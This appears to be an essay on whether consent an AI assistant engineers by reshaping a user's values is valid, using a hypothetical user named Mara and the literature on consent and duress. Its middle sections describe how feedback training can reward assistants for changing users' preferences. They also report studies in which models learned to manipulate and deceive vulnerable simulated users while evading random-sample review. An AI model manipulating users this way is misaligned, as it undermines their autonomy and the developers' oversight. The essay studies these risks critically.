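Some people ask an assistant to make their value judgements for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had an AI model classify the conversations. On a test set, the model's ratings were nearly always within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

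A conversation counted as severe if the user was systematically handing moral judgement over to the assistant, for example by telling it that she trusted nobody else's ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations met this standard. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, including the risk that the user would form false beliefs or let the assistant script important actions. The rate was under 1 per cent for software development, which made up a much larger share of use.

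In a typical case, a user describes a quarrel with her boyfriend and asks whether she was wrong. The assistant calls him manipulative and tells her to leave him. She thanks it and asks what to write to him. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Mara, by contrast, never asked her assistant how much she should value privacy.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 5,500, a user had acted on the assistant's words in a way that didn't reflect the user's own values. Some had sent messages that the assistant wrote and regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which someone had clearly ended up with value judgements that weren't their own. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so they would have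 missed Mara, who is happy with her new values. Sharma and colleagues warn against taking the absence of detected cases as evidence that there are none.

These conversations don't show whether people reason differently after months of asking an assistant for verdicts. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" every evening may be losing the habit of working it out herself, or she may be using the assistant the way other people talk things over with a sister. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided judgement before and after a long period of use. The persuasion experiments show only that people reason poorly about a flood of claims as they receive it, since they couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

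### How training can reward changing people

An assistant could learn to influence its users' values even if nobody at the firm wanted it to. Developers commonly collect people's reactions to an assistant's replies, train a second model to predict those reactions, and then train the assistant to give replies that the second model scores highly. The assistant can get a high score, or reward, by giving users what they want. If its training covers enough of the conversation, it can also do this by changing what they want to something easier to provide.

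A two-step example with invented numbers shows how. At the first step, Mara's assistant can help with her tax return, which she would score 2, or tell her a moving story about a patient, which she would score 1. At the second step, it can help plan her mother's birthday, which she would score 2 whether or not she had heard the story, or offer her the data licence. She would score the offer −5 with her original values, but 4 after hearing the story, because the story changes her values.

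| What the assistant does | Scored by her values at each step | Scored by her original values throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return, then birthday | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Patient's story, then licence | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

A system trained to maximize only the next score would do the tax return, while one trained to maximize the total would tell the story. Mara likes the story less, but it raises the scores she gives later. The training needn't include any instruction to change her, because the total is higher when she changes.

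*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a general model of such cases. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of decision-making by a machine, a system in state *s*ₜ takes an action *a*ₜ and arrives in a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, and one fixed function *R* scores the step. The 2024 model instead has a family of scoring functions, *R*_θ, where θ represents what the person values at the time, and the system's actions can change θ. The same step can therefore score differently under θ and θ′, just as the offer of a licence gets −5 from the earlier Mara and 4 from the later one. The paper shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence when people's preferences can change.

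In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment provides evidence about what models can learn in training, but not about how easily real people would be manipulated.

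In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a real person's opinion. They then had a persuader generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, and slightly less accurate. It raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Gains for the commercial models were smaller. The researchers set out to increase persuasion and succeeded, as Mara's firm did when it trained for signatures.

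The evidence from real users is more indirect for influence that nobody asked for. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. They also examined a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward in training. Although it had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Training on ratings like these could teach an assistant to make judgments for users. The findings don't show that any assistant has learned to change people to earn better ratings, and some users may simply like being told what to do.

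The 2024 paper on changing preferences compares eight natural standards for the reward that might remove the incentive, and finds that each may either permit unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. Mara's case suggests why. If the assistant were rewarded according to the values she held in January, it would never tell the story in order to offer the licence. But suppose that her sister falls ill in March, and that in June Mara decides, for that reason alone, to give her records to the hospital's researchers. An assistant still rewarded according to her January values would have to try to talk her out of it.

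## Can consent be invalid when the person is responsible for giving it?

If Mara challenged the licence, the firm could reply that she read it, thought it over and signed, so she is responsible for the signature and must accept what it permits. This assumes that anyone responsible for consenting has validly consented. Some philosophers hold views close to this. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, names Heidi Hurd among those who tie the conditions for valid consent closely to those for moral responsibility.

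Yes, consent can be invalid even when the person is responsible for giving it, and it can also be valid when they aren't responsible. Often, though, both responsibility and valid consent are missing. A toddler who gives away her coat isn't to blame for losing it, and she hasn't given anyone permission to keep it.

### Answerable, but no permission

In Enoch's basic example, Badguy will beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him. Goodguy pays, but the money doesn't become Badguy's. Still, Goodguy may later be proud that he did what was safest for himself and everyone nearby. That pride would make no sense if the payment had merely happened to him, like a muscle spasm.

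It can also make sense to blame someone for giving invalid consent. Suppose a robber stops a woman who is carrying a ring and the cash she promised her son for a school trip. The robber will accept either, and she hands over the cash because she is fond of the ring. She may owe her son an apology for that choice, but her consent doesn't give the robber a right to the cash.

A person can even deserve praise for consent that is invalid. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) imagine that Yadira tells Dashawn, who is concerned for refugees, that she is collecting for a refugee children's charity. He gives her fifty dollars, which she always meant to keep. Bromwich and Millum think her lie makes his consent invalid. Yet he gave the money out of kindness, and most people would give him credit for that even after learning that she kept it.

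Enoch leaves room to defend the link between responsibility and consent. He thinks people always consent to one thing *rather than another*. Goodguy consented to paying rather than being beaten, and he may be responsible for that choice. He never consented to paying rather than keeping his money and staying unhurt. So one could say that Goodguy is responsible for the first and didn't validly consent to the second. This wouldn't help Mara's firm much, because we would still need to know which comparison matters, and we can't learn that from her responsibility for signing.

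### The same pressure, different results

*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) provides the clearest evidence that the validity of consent depends on more than the state of the person consenting. A customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one version, he tells the owner that if she refuses, he will stop coming, which will cost the club $1,000. In another, he says he will spread false rumours if she refuses, which will cost the club the same amount. In both versions, she can't afford the loss, so she lets him in.

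Dougherty thinks her consent is valid in the first version but not in the second, although she acts just as voluntarily in both. If so, she also seems equally responsible in both, since she knows the same amount and reasons in the same way about the same sum. The customer, however, was entitled to take his business elsewhere but not to lie about the club.

To decide whether to blame the owner for letting the customer in, we can look at what she knew, what she wanted and how hard it would have been to refuse. Her permission also changes what he owes her, so we have to ask whether he may rely on it. Dougherty explains this through the complaints people can make against each other. Suppose a bully threatens to smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and she agrees. If she complains about the pinch, he may answer that she agreed to it. She can reply that he wronged her by getting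 her agreement with a threat, so her original complaint stands.

On the principle that Dougherty draws from this, consent is normally invalid when:

1. The person consents only because someone attaches a penalty to refusing.
2. She has a legitimate complaint against that person for attaching the penalty to her refusal.
3. Her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives to refuse.

The last condition excludes complaints unrelated to the pressure. If the customer had promised never to make even legitimate threats, he would break that promise by threatening to stay away. The owner could complain about the broken promise, but her consent would still be valid.

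Dougherty thinks consent can be invalid whenever an illegitimate threat is what moved the person to give it, even if the penalty wasn't hard to resist. He thinks the difficulty of resisting matters when someone pleads duress as an excuse for wrongdoing. Bromwich and Millum give an example in which that excuse fails. Bo wants Sinead to break Chuck's arm, and because she already hates Chuck, a weak threat is enough to make her do it. The threat doesn't excuse her. Now suppose Bo uses an equally weak threat to get Sinead to lend him her bicycle. On Dougherty's view, she could be fully responsible for lending it, and Bo could still have no right to ride it.

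Bromwich and Millum might not agree about the bicycle. They think a threat invalidates consent only if it is strong enough to control the decision, so Yadira wouldn't invalidate Dashawn's consent by threatening only to stroke his hair. But they, too, look at what the other party did to get the consent.

### Permission without basic desert

If Pereboom's four-case argument succeeds, nobody in a deterministic world deserves praise or blame in the basic sense. A patient who agrees to a knee operation wouldn't deserve praise for her courage, or blame for putting it off for years. But her consent would still matter. A surgeon who operated without asking would take away her say over her own body, and she has as much reason to want that say in a deterministic world as in any other.

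The reasons that Renzo gives for having the power to consent also survive, because none of them depends on anyone deserving praise or blame.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, connects consent to the value of autonomy, by which he means having control over one's own life. He says we can't rule out that people's lives have this value even if free will and moral responsibility are illusions. He also mentions that someone might be fully responsible for choosing a life with very little autonomy, such as life in a cult that regulates every detail.

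In *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, Dougherty (2020) says that consent matters morally only as an exercise of a person's free will, but he uses "free will" in a fairly modest sense. He thinks a patient who agrees to treatment because she fears a disease can consent of her own free will, while a person who agrees because she fears an illegitimate penalty does not. Determinism involves no such penalty, so his claim lends little support to the objection that consent needs free will as much as blame does.

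A sceptic about free will could still claim that consent rests on the same mistake as blame, but there seems to be good reason to doubt this, whatever we think of Pereboom's argument. If the claim were true, a surgeon who operates on a willing patient would have no more permission than one whose patient is shouting at him to stop.

### When the threat comes from someone else

Whether a threat affects what someone owes can also depend on whom they would be paying. Enoch changes his example so that Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy, and Goodguy hires a bodyguard. He wouldn't have hired anyone without the threat, but he plainly owes the bodyguard his fee. In a less clear variation, Badguy orders Goodguy to pay a bystander who knows nothing about the threat. These cases are puzzling if a threat simply cancels consent, because then it shouldn't matter who receives the money.

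Enoch's solution depends on what Goodguy is entitled to, and from whom. Goodguy is entitled to have Badguy leave him both unhurt and with his money. He has no such right against the bodyguard, so the bodyguard may treat the threat as he would an approaching flood. If the bodyguard is secretly working with Badguy, the bodyguard can no longer treat the threat that way and isn't entitled to the fee.

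The bystander may accept the money in good faith. If Goodguy later explains what happened, Enoch thinks the bystander should give it back, just as someone who finds cash should return it when the owner turns up. A bystander who knows about the threat from the start should take the money only for safekeeping, as long as this isn't a burden to him.

Dougherty reaches similar results by asking what the threatened person really wants the receiver to do. In one of his cases, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She asks the bystander to do it, and he doesn't wrong her, because he is carrying out her wishes in a situation he can't change. In another case, the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. The stranger knows the request alone will save her glasses. He would wrong her by pinching her, because she doesn't want him to.

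However, consent can be invalid even when the receiver is innocent. Suppose a woman lends a new neighbour her car because she believes he will hit her if she refuses. He has never thought of hitting her. Dougherty (2020) argues that her consent is invalid even though the neighbour neither caused her belief nor knew about it. He admits that this view restricts people who act in good faith.

### From threats to engineered reasons

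Dougherty limits his principle to penalties, and Mara's assistant didn't threaten her with any, so the principle would have to be extended to cover manipulation. An extended version might say that consent is normally invalid if a person gives it only because of reasons or values that the receiver produced, and their effect on her decision gives her a legitimate complaint about how he produced them.

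This gives a plausible result for Nora, the viola player. She has an obvious complaint against the cellist, because he paid a hypnotist to fill her with enthusiasm while she slept, and the permission he got that way doesn't entitle him to sell her car. We can reach this result without deciding whether she would be to blame for something else she did out of enthusiasm, or even whether the enthusiasm is her own.

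Mara's case is harder. The extended principle wouldn't apply in some of the 100 invented variations on her six months, because she would have signed without the assistant. In the others, we would have to show that she has a legitimate complaint. Dougherty relies on a separate explanation of why it is wrong to control people by threatening them. That is easy to give when someone threatens to smash a pair of glasses, but we have no equally clear explanation of what is wrong with telling people true stories at good moments.

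It is also unclear whether the firm must have intended to influence her. In another of Dougherty's examples, a man knows that he will lose his temper and smash a woman's glasses if she won't let him pinch her. He warns her because he doesn't want this to happen. Her consent is still invalid, even though he means well and isn't trying to control her.

Renzo gives intention more weight. In his example, his son accidentally injures him while trying to steal from his car, and he has to let his son amputate a finger to save the hand. Renzo thinks his consent is valid because his son didn't create the choice in order to control his deliberation. The two examples are compatible, since the man with the temper would smash the glasses himself, while the son isn't threatening to do anything further. But they suggest different answers about a firm that rewarded its assistant only for revenue and never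 planned what the assistant did to Mara.

Now suppose Mara also lets a university hospital use her records, and the hospital has never heard of the assistant. By analogy with the bodyguard, the hospital could treat her new interest in research as part of the circumstances, but the firm couldn't treat its own assistant's work that way. If the hospital had paid the firm to find willing patients, it would be more like the bodyguard who works with Badguy.

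The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the assistant changed Mara's preferences. Goodguy would have preferred losing some money to being beaten long before he met Badguy. Enoch relies on this when he says that the decision to pay the bodyguard is fully Goodguy's own, because the threat made the preference relevant but didn't produce it. Mara preferred to keep her records private in January and preferred to share them by June, so the hospital can't say that her consent rests on a preference the assistant left unchanged.

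Whether the hospital can rely on Mara's consent depends on what is wrong with it. If the problem is that her values aren't her own, the hospital's innocence doesn't seem to help. If the problem is that the firm wronged her, her consent may be valid for the hospital but not for the firm. The case of Paul, the father who took out a loan after scientists gave him new values, gives some support to the second view, because many people would expect him to repay the bank. But the bank has already handed over its money, whereas the hospital could stop using Mara's records without losing anything it had given her.

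### Preferences that injustice has shaped

Enoch's 2020 paper offers a way to combine the two views. On this account, a preference can fail to be a person's own partly because of a wrong in how it was formed.

He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Someone has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has what he calls nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine what happens. If a smoker wants to quit and her flatmate hides her cigarettes, the flatmate may serve her commitments but override her sovereignty.

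Enoch's main example is a woman in a patriarchal society who eats too little so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wholeheartedly approves of this. Enoch thinks that once the oppression had shaped her deeply enough, her preference would count as autonomous under theories like Frankfurt's and Christman's, which judge autonomy by whether there is conflict or alienation within the person, and he finds that hard to accept.

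Enoch also doesn't think the problem is the content of her preference. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love, in a society where nobody expected it of her. He concludes that a preference is not fully autonomous if it was caused, in the right sort of way, by unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights. The more serious the injustice, or the more it shaped the preference, the less autonomous the preference is.

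Enoch specifies the right sort of part because of cases like this one. A kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with little except a piano. The man comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this love, but Enoch thinks the love is autonomous because the injustice of the kidnapping was incidental to the love. He admits he has no exact rule for such cases.

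This approach could apply to Beth's patient companion, which used her reasoning instead of bypassing it, as long as the companion wronged her. But Enoch says the injustice can't be the same loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. We can't say that the firm wronged Mara by giving her values that weren't her own, and then use that wrong to show that the values aren't hers. We would need a different wrong, such as using private messages about her health to choose its stories after promising not to read them.

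Even a preference that isn't autonomous may support some kind of consent. Enoch suggests that the power to consent might keep some of its importance without autonomy. Refusing to take a woman's word about what she wants because of where her preferences came from can also be an attack on her sovereignty. If she insists she really wants to become a man's third wife, she can reasonably ask why that is our business.

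### Pettigrew's objections and his alternative

Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) gives two objections to Enoch's criterion. The first is a counterexample in which a gay man in a violently homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. He realises that he can't end the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them, and he would now choose collective action even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the man doesn't act autonomously when he acts on it.

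Enoch might answer that the man has made the preference his own, since Enoch allows that people can sometimes do this by endorsing a preference later. That is reasonable, but it means we have to judge a preference by both the injustice that started it and what happened afterwards.

Pettigrew's second objection is that the criterion may be circular. A society might offer women moderately caring roles and men moderately selfish ones, and everyone in it might grow up wanting the role they will get. We could judge whether the society is unjust by asking whether people get what they want. They do, but that counts in the society's favor only if their preferences aren't suspect. On Enoch's criterion, whether they are suspect depends on whether the society is unjust. So there may be no fact about either question.

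The same difficulty would arise if a firm taught people to want whatever it planned to take from them. It is less serious if we can identify a wrong without asking whether anyone ended up satisfied. For example, a firm that breaks its promise not to read a woman's messages has wronged her, even if she is delighted with the result.

Pettigrew offers an alternative in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, published on the Blog of the APA. He asks why some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can support fully effective consent while others can't, and thinks the answer lies in how they were formed.

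In one of Pettigrew's examples, your family punished you whenever you wanted anything for yourself, so you now always put other people's wishes first. You offer a visitor an ornament for this reason. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong for the visitor to take it, though perhaps less wrong than if you hadn't offered it. In another example, you agree to a risky experimental operation because everything in your society has taught you that only a productive life is worth living. Again, he thinks your consent is less than fully effective.

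Pettigrew contrasts these cases with the case of Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child changes Holt's mind. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem like a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though it rests on preferences that Holt acquired under unjust pressure.

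He explains the difference by how much room each process leaves a person to make up her own mind, and what resources it leaves her for doing so. Involuntary hypnosis would leave no room, and punishment leaves little. A society with only one idea of a good life may leave more room, but it deprives people of other ways of thinking. Holt had no fair choice about becoming a parent, but was then free to pay attention to the child and decide what to make of the experience.

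Holt's case is less clear than Pettigrew suggests. As he notes, people also come to prefer things because they have already chosen them. A parent who can't undo a decision has a strong motive to see it as a good one, and to an observer this could look much like paying close attention.

Attention is also less reassuring when someone else selects what a person attends to. Holt spends time with an actual child and presumably sees the dull days and the illnesses too, whereas Mara learned about medical research largely through stories the assistant had selected. Nobody punished her for disagreeing, so she had plenty of room to make up her own mind, but it is less clear that she had the resources to do so. However, Pettigrew discusses only unjust social pressure in the Blog of the APA essay.

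### What the receiver knows

Deception is a more familiar case, and a deceived person can also reason well and approve of her decision. Bromwich and Millum distinguish two requirements for valid consent that are easy to confuse. The disclosure requirement is about what the person receiving consent must say, and the understanding requirement is about what the person giving it must understand. They think deception invalidates consent because it violates the disclosure requirement.

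They argue against Dougherty's earlier view that people consent only to what they would still accept if they knew all about it. In his example, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known, so on this view her consent is invalid, though Candace is blameless.

Bromwich and Millum think the consent is valid. Candace knew no more than Courtney did, so she couldn't use the fact about Stalin to control Courtney's decision. If Candace had known it, and known that Courtney would care, she could have controlled the decision by lying, and Bromwich and Millum would then count the consent as invalid.

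Courtney could be equally ignorant in both versions, think the same thoughts, and be just as responsible for saying yes. The versions differ only in what Candace knows and does. This is a strong reason not to infer that consent is valid from the fact that the person is responsible for giving it.

The earlier view would also demand a lot of receivers. As Bromwich and Millum point out, two people about to sleep together after a successful first date probably each have some trait that would put the other off. If any such trait invalidated consent, they would need to spend at least an hour questioning each other first. The view also makes it hard to distinguish consent that someone regrets from consent that was never valid.

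For Bromwich and Millum, staying silent can count as deception when the silence suggests something false. A doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one deceives the patient without lying. Mara could make a similar argument if the assistant's manner suggested that it had no stake in her decision. Her argument would be strongest if knowing about the training would have made her refuse, and the firm had reason to think so. If she wouldn't have cared, the firm may have behaved badly without invalidating the licence.

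Bromwich and Millum say that deception makes consent involuntary, which seems to conflict with Dougherty's claim that the nightclub owner acts equally voluntarily in both versions. The conflict may be mostly about words, because Bromwich and Millum are concerned with *illegitimate* control and so already have to ask what the receiver was entitled to do. The answer is usually clear for lies and threats, but for true stories they would face the same difficulty as anyone who extends Dougherty's principle.

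### Permission with something still owed

Consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Enoch mentions boxing, which might be wrong even between willing boxers because it is so harmful. But a punch in the ring is much less wrong than the same punch thrown at a stranger, because the boxer agreed to fight. This would suit people who think that manipulation comes in degrees and expect its effect on consent to vary with the degree.

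Renzo describes another possibility, in which consent gives permission but leaves something owed. He imagines watching on a security camera as his estranged son goes to take money from his car. He doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he silently waives his right to the money. Renzo thinks this counts as consent, so his son doesn't wrong him by taking the money. But he thinks the consent is defective, and that the son still ought to apologise, explain himself or make amends, though his father no longer has a right to this.

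The consent is defective because the son would have taken the money anyway. Ideally, other people let our consent guide what they do to us, but here the father adjusted his consent to what his son was about to do. Renzo thinks the son would still owe his father something even if he needed the money to prevent a tragedy and so wasn't to blame for taking it. At the least, he might owe his father an explanation.

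Mara's firm is in a slightly different position because it waited for her signature, and we can suppose it wouldn't have taken her records without one. So her consent isn't defective in Renzo's sense. But the firm wanted the records from the start and shaped her will to fit its plan, which also reverses the way consent is supposed to work. If we extend Renzo's idea to cases like this, the firm might be allowed to use her records and still owe her an explanation of how it got them.

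That seems about right for Colin, who told Greta the truth about a reasonable lease. It seems far too lenient for the cellist, who would keep the money from Nora's car and owe her little more than an apology. In Mara's case, an honest explanation would also let her decide about the licence knowing what the firm had trained its assistant to do, which she didn't know when she signed.

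## Can a person make engineered consent her own, in advance or afterwards?

Suppose that a year after Mara signs, the firm sends her a letter explaining what it had trained the assistant to do. She is annoyed for an evening, then writes back that she would sign again. Or suppose she had known all along, because in January she asked the firm to make her less guarded about her records. In both versions she makes the firm's project her own, and this might repair whatever was wrong with her consent.

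### Growing into an implanted value

Mele's 2019 condition covers only very recent manipulation, so it doesn't settle whether Sally would be responsible after living by the killer's values for twenty years. Mele says that people are sometimes responsible for acts that come from implanted values, but his condition doesn't specify when that responsibility begins.

One of Mele's newer stories is about two small boys, Mickey, who is very nice, and Mike, who is a rascal. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with ones like Mickey's, and the next morning he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit, because he didn't consent to the change and would have had no chance of being kind without it. McKenna, writing about a similar pair of children, thinks it doesn't matter how they got their first values, since neither child had any control over that.

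We can take the story further than either philosopher does and imagine that Mike is still kind at thirty. It would be very odd to say that he has never deserved credit for any kind act, so something must have changed since that first morning.

Mike's kindness seems to have become his own because he met things that could have changed his mind, and he was able to change it. Time alone wouldn't have been enough. If he had fallen into a coma that night and woken at thirty, he would deserve no more credit for his first kind act than he did for his kindness as a small child. New experience helps more. Perhaps a friend took advantage of him at school, and he learned to be kind without lending people money. But experience doesn't help much if it couldn't have changed the person's mind. The lonely student whose only friends were her recruiter's group had plenty of new experiences, but they all supported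 the same view. Mike didn't need to know about the manipulators, since few people know where their kindness came from.

Ordinary children become responsible without any earlier responsibility to build on, and a manipulated adult might do the same. Haji and Cuypers come closest to a theory of how this works. They judge a child's early influences by whether those influences let her become responsible later, and the brainwashed Beth might be seen as beginning a second childhood.

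The comparison leaves out the values Beth lost. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame even little Mickey if manipulators made him a rascal, partly because he had already had a modest share in shaping his own values. Beth had shaped hers over many years. A second childhood might explain how the new values could become hers, but she would still have a complaint about losing the old ones.

Some philosophers would say that less has to change. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020), a commentary on Mele's book, suggests that a manipulated reversal of values may reduce a person's blame but doesn't remove it completely. According to De Marco and Cyr, McKenna held in 2004 that victims of such reversals lack responsibility only for the characters they act from. On that view, Sally could later become responsible for her new character by keeping it when she could have changed it.

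De Marco and Cyr also mention real people whose values change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control, such as some new parents and religious converts. We don't wait five years to accept that a new father's devotion is his own. But he begins testing that devotion as soon as he has it, by getting up at night to care for the baby.

### Keeping the value and cancelling the agreement

In another of De Marco and Cyr's stories, an electromagnetic storm changes a gentle woman called Natalie overnight, much as the psychologists changed Sally. If Natalie's new values ever become her own, they will presumably do so in the same way as Sally's. But Natalie never gave permission for the change.

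Making a value one's own is different from ratifying the agreement it led to. Nora has given permission, so when she learns about the hypnotist she has to decide both whether to go on practising for three hours a night and whether the cellist may keep the money from her car. She could go on loving the viola and still want the money back, or she could give up the viola and let the sale stand because the car was old.

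Contract lawyers distinguish void agreements from voidable ones. A void agreement never had any legal effect. If someone forges a woman's signature on a lease, she has no agreement to cancel. A voidable agreement, such as one obtained by fraud or undue influence, takes effect, but the wronged party can cancel or confirm it. If she confirms it after learning the truth and escaping the influence, she generally can't cancel it later.

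Moral consent needn't follow contract law, and writers on medical consent often don't need the lawyers' distinction. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* uses "non-consensual" both for treatment without consent and for treatment with consent that coercion invalidated. This is reasonable if the question is whether the doctor had permission, because he lacked it in both cases. The distinction becomes useful when we ask what the wronged person can do next.

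If Mara's licence is like a void agreement, the firm has wronged her every day it used her records. Her letter can give the firm permission from now on, and she can forgive the past use, but neither makes it true that the firm had permission last March. If the licence is more like a voidable agreement, the firm had permission all along, though she could withdraw it because of how the firm got it. Her letter gives up that ground for withdrawing it. Only she can choose whether to withdraw the permission or let it stand, so the firm couldn't use its own trick to get out of a promise to pay her for the records.

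The English case *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows how confirmation can go wrong. A woman joined a religious sisterhood that forbade its members to seek outside advice without the superior's permission, and she gave the superior most of her property. She left in 1879 and asked for what remained of the property in 1885. The judges thought that, because of the influence she had been under, she could have recovered it if she had asked promptly. But two of the three held that she had waited too long, because she had been free to take advice for years.

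A person's silence through six years of freedom and good advice is some evidence that she accepts what she did. It would be much weaker evidence if she were still living in the convent. Mara's silence is even weaker evidence while she talks to the assistant every morning.

### Approval that the influence produced

The main objection to later approval is that the manipulation may have produced it too. An example from Douglas (2024), *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, illustrates this. Your housemate Lucien has been a little gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain, which lifts his mood for a week. Douglas thinks you wrong Lucien by doing this.

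Suppose, going beyond Douglas's example, that you confess on the second day and Lucien laughs and thanks you. His thanks don't count for much, because you have just made him easier to please. It would be better to ask him again in two weeks, when the effect has gone. If he is still glad then, he has approved of what you did while in his gloomier state, and you didn't influence that approval.

Mara can't put off judging the change until her old values return, since it may be permanent, and she has only her new values to judge it by.

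Taken without limit, though, this objection would discredit everyone's approval of anything. Nora judges her ordinary love of music partly by values that her father and her teacher gave her. An approval can still be worth something if it might well have gone the other way, and some circumstances make this more likely:

- The influence has stopped, and enough time has passed for its direct effects to fade.
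- The person knows what happened, from someone other than the party that did it.
- She has heard from people who disagree with her new view and gain nothing from her answer.
- She can refuse at little cost.

For Mara, this might mean spending a year without the assistant, getting an outsider's account of its training, and having a long talk with the sister who thought she was mad to sign. The firm should also delete her records and ask whether she wants to send them again. Asking whether she wants to leave things as they are would take advantage of people's tendency to grow fonder of what they have already chosen.

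Waiting would help considerably if the AI had mostly changed Mara's opinions, since most of the AI's effect in the persuasion experiments had disappeared within ten months. If her enthusiasm survived a year without hearing from the AI, something else in her life would probably be supporting it by then.

Waiting would help Beth much less, because her brainwashers made a permanent change. She could meet every item on the list and still judge the dean by the values he had ordered for her. If her old friends reminded her of what she used to say about a balanced life, she would remember saying it, but it might no longer move her. So later approval is least informative when the manipulation was most thorough. That seems right, though it is hard on Beth, who may sincerely want to put the matter behind her. She can at least forgive the dean without proving anything about where her values came from.

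A later agreement could also be valid without showing that the first one was. If Mara sends her records again after that year, the firm can rely on the new permission and stop defending the old one. But the new permission has to pass the same tests. If she gives it only because of reasons the firm produced to get the first signature, it is engineered consent too.

### Asking to be changed

People often ask others to change them. A man who hates exercise hires a coach, hoping to come to like it. A woman enters a convent to become more devout, and would be disappointed if she stayed the same.

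Mele's condition doesn't apply to Nora if she hires the hypnotist herself, because the change then results from her own decision. This removes only one reason for denying that she acts freely afterwards, and her request to the hypnotist doesn't give the cellist permission to sell her car.

Douglas's work helps explain what such a request does. He argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, much like the better-known right against interference with their bodies. He uses "right" to mean that others have a duty not to interfere, though stronger considerations can sometimes override that duty. He thinks people can waive the right. For example, suppose a fully competent patient agrees that, if she becomes delirious, her doctor may hold her down and inject her with a calming drug. If she does become delirious and the doctor does this, the doctor probably doesn't infringe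 her right against bodily interference. Douglas assumes that people can waive the right against mental interference in the same way.

Not every influence on a person's mind needs a waiver. If I make you believe that it will rain by stimulating your brain, I interfere with your mind, but if I truthfully tell you the forecast, I only influence it. Douglas's 2026 book *Protecting Minds* extends the right to cover some influences that change people's minds through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Its examples include subliminal images and the "loot boxes" in computer games, which work by conditioning. Mara was responding to reasons when she listened to true stories about patients, so on this account the assistant may not have needed her permission for much of what it did. It is less clear whether it needed permission to time the stories as it did. If they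 worked because she was tired, and would have worked even if they had given her only weak reasons, her case is more like that of the loot boxes.

When someone does need permission, it is harder to say how specific it has to be. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025), in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, point out that philosophers have discussed the requirement of valid consent much less often for psychological interventions than for medical ones. The delirious patient's permission is a good model of specific permission because it covers a particular treatment in a particular emergency, whereas "Make me a better person" covers almost anything.

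In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post about his book, Douglas says he thinks the wrongness of interfering with a mental state may depend on how important the state is. A state might be important because much else depends on it, like the belief that science is a reliable guide to the truth, or because the person treats it as important, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. If that is right, it seems sensible to ask for more specific permission before changing more important states. A man's general request for help with motivation could cover his feelings about the gym, but not his feelings about his dead friend, even if grief is what stops him from exercising.

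One change can also lead to others. Douglas imagines someone slipping a mood-lifting drug into your coffee. Over the following days, partly because you feel less gloomy, you develop a passion for model trains. He isn't sure whether the passion should count when we judge how serious the interference was. It is similarly unclear whether permission for a change covers its later effects. If you had asked for the drug, you could hardly complain about the trains, since anyone who cheers up may take up a hobby. You would have a stronger complaint if the supplier also owned a model shop and had noticed that cheerful customers buy trains.

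Suppose Mara did ask the firm in January to help her become less guarded. If she knew what it wanted and what it would do, she would have little to complain about when she relaxed about her records. If she said only that she would like to be more generous, her request might cover stories about charities, but it wouldn't cover six months of work towards a licence she had never heard of.

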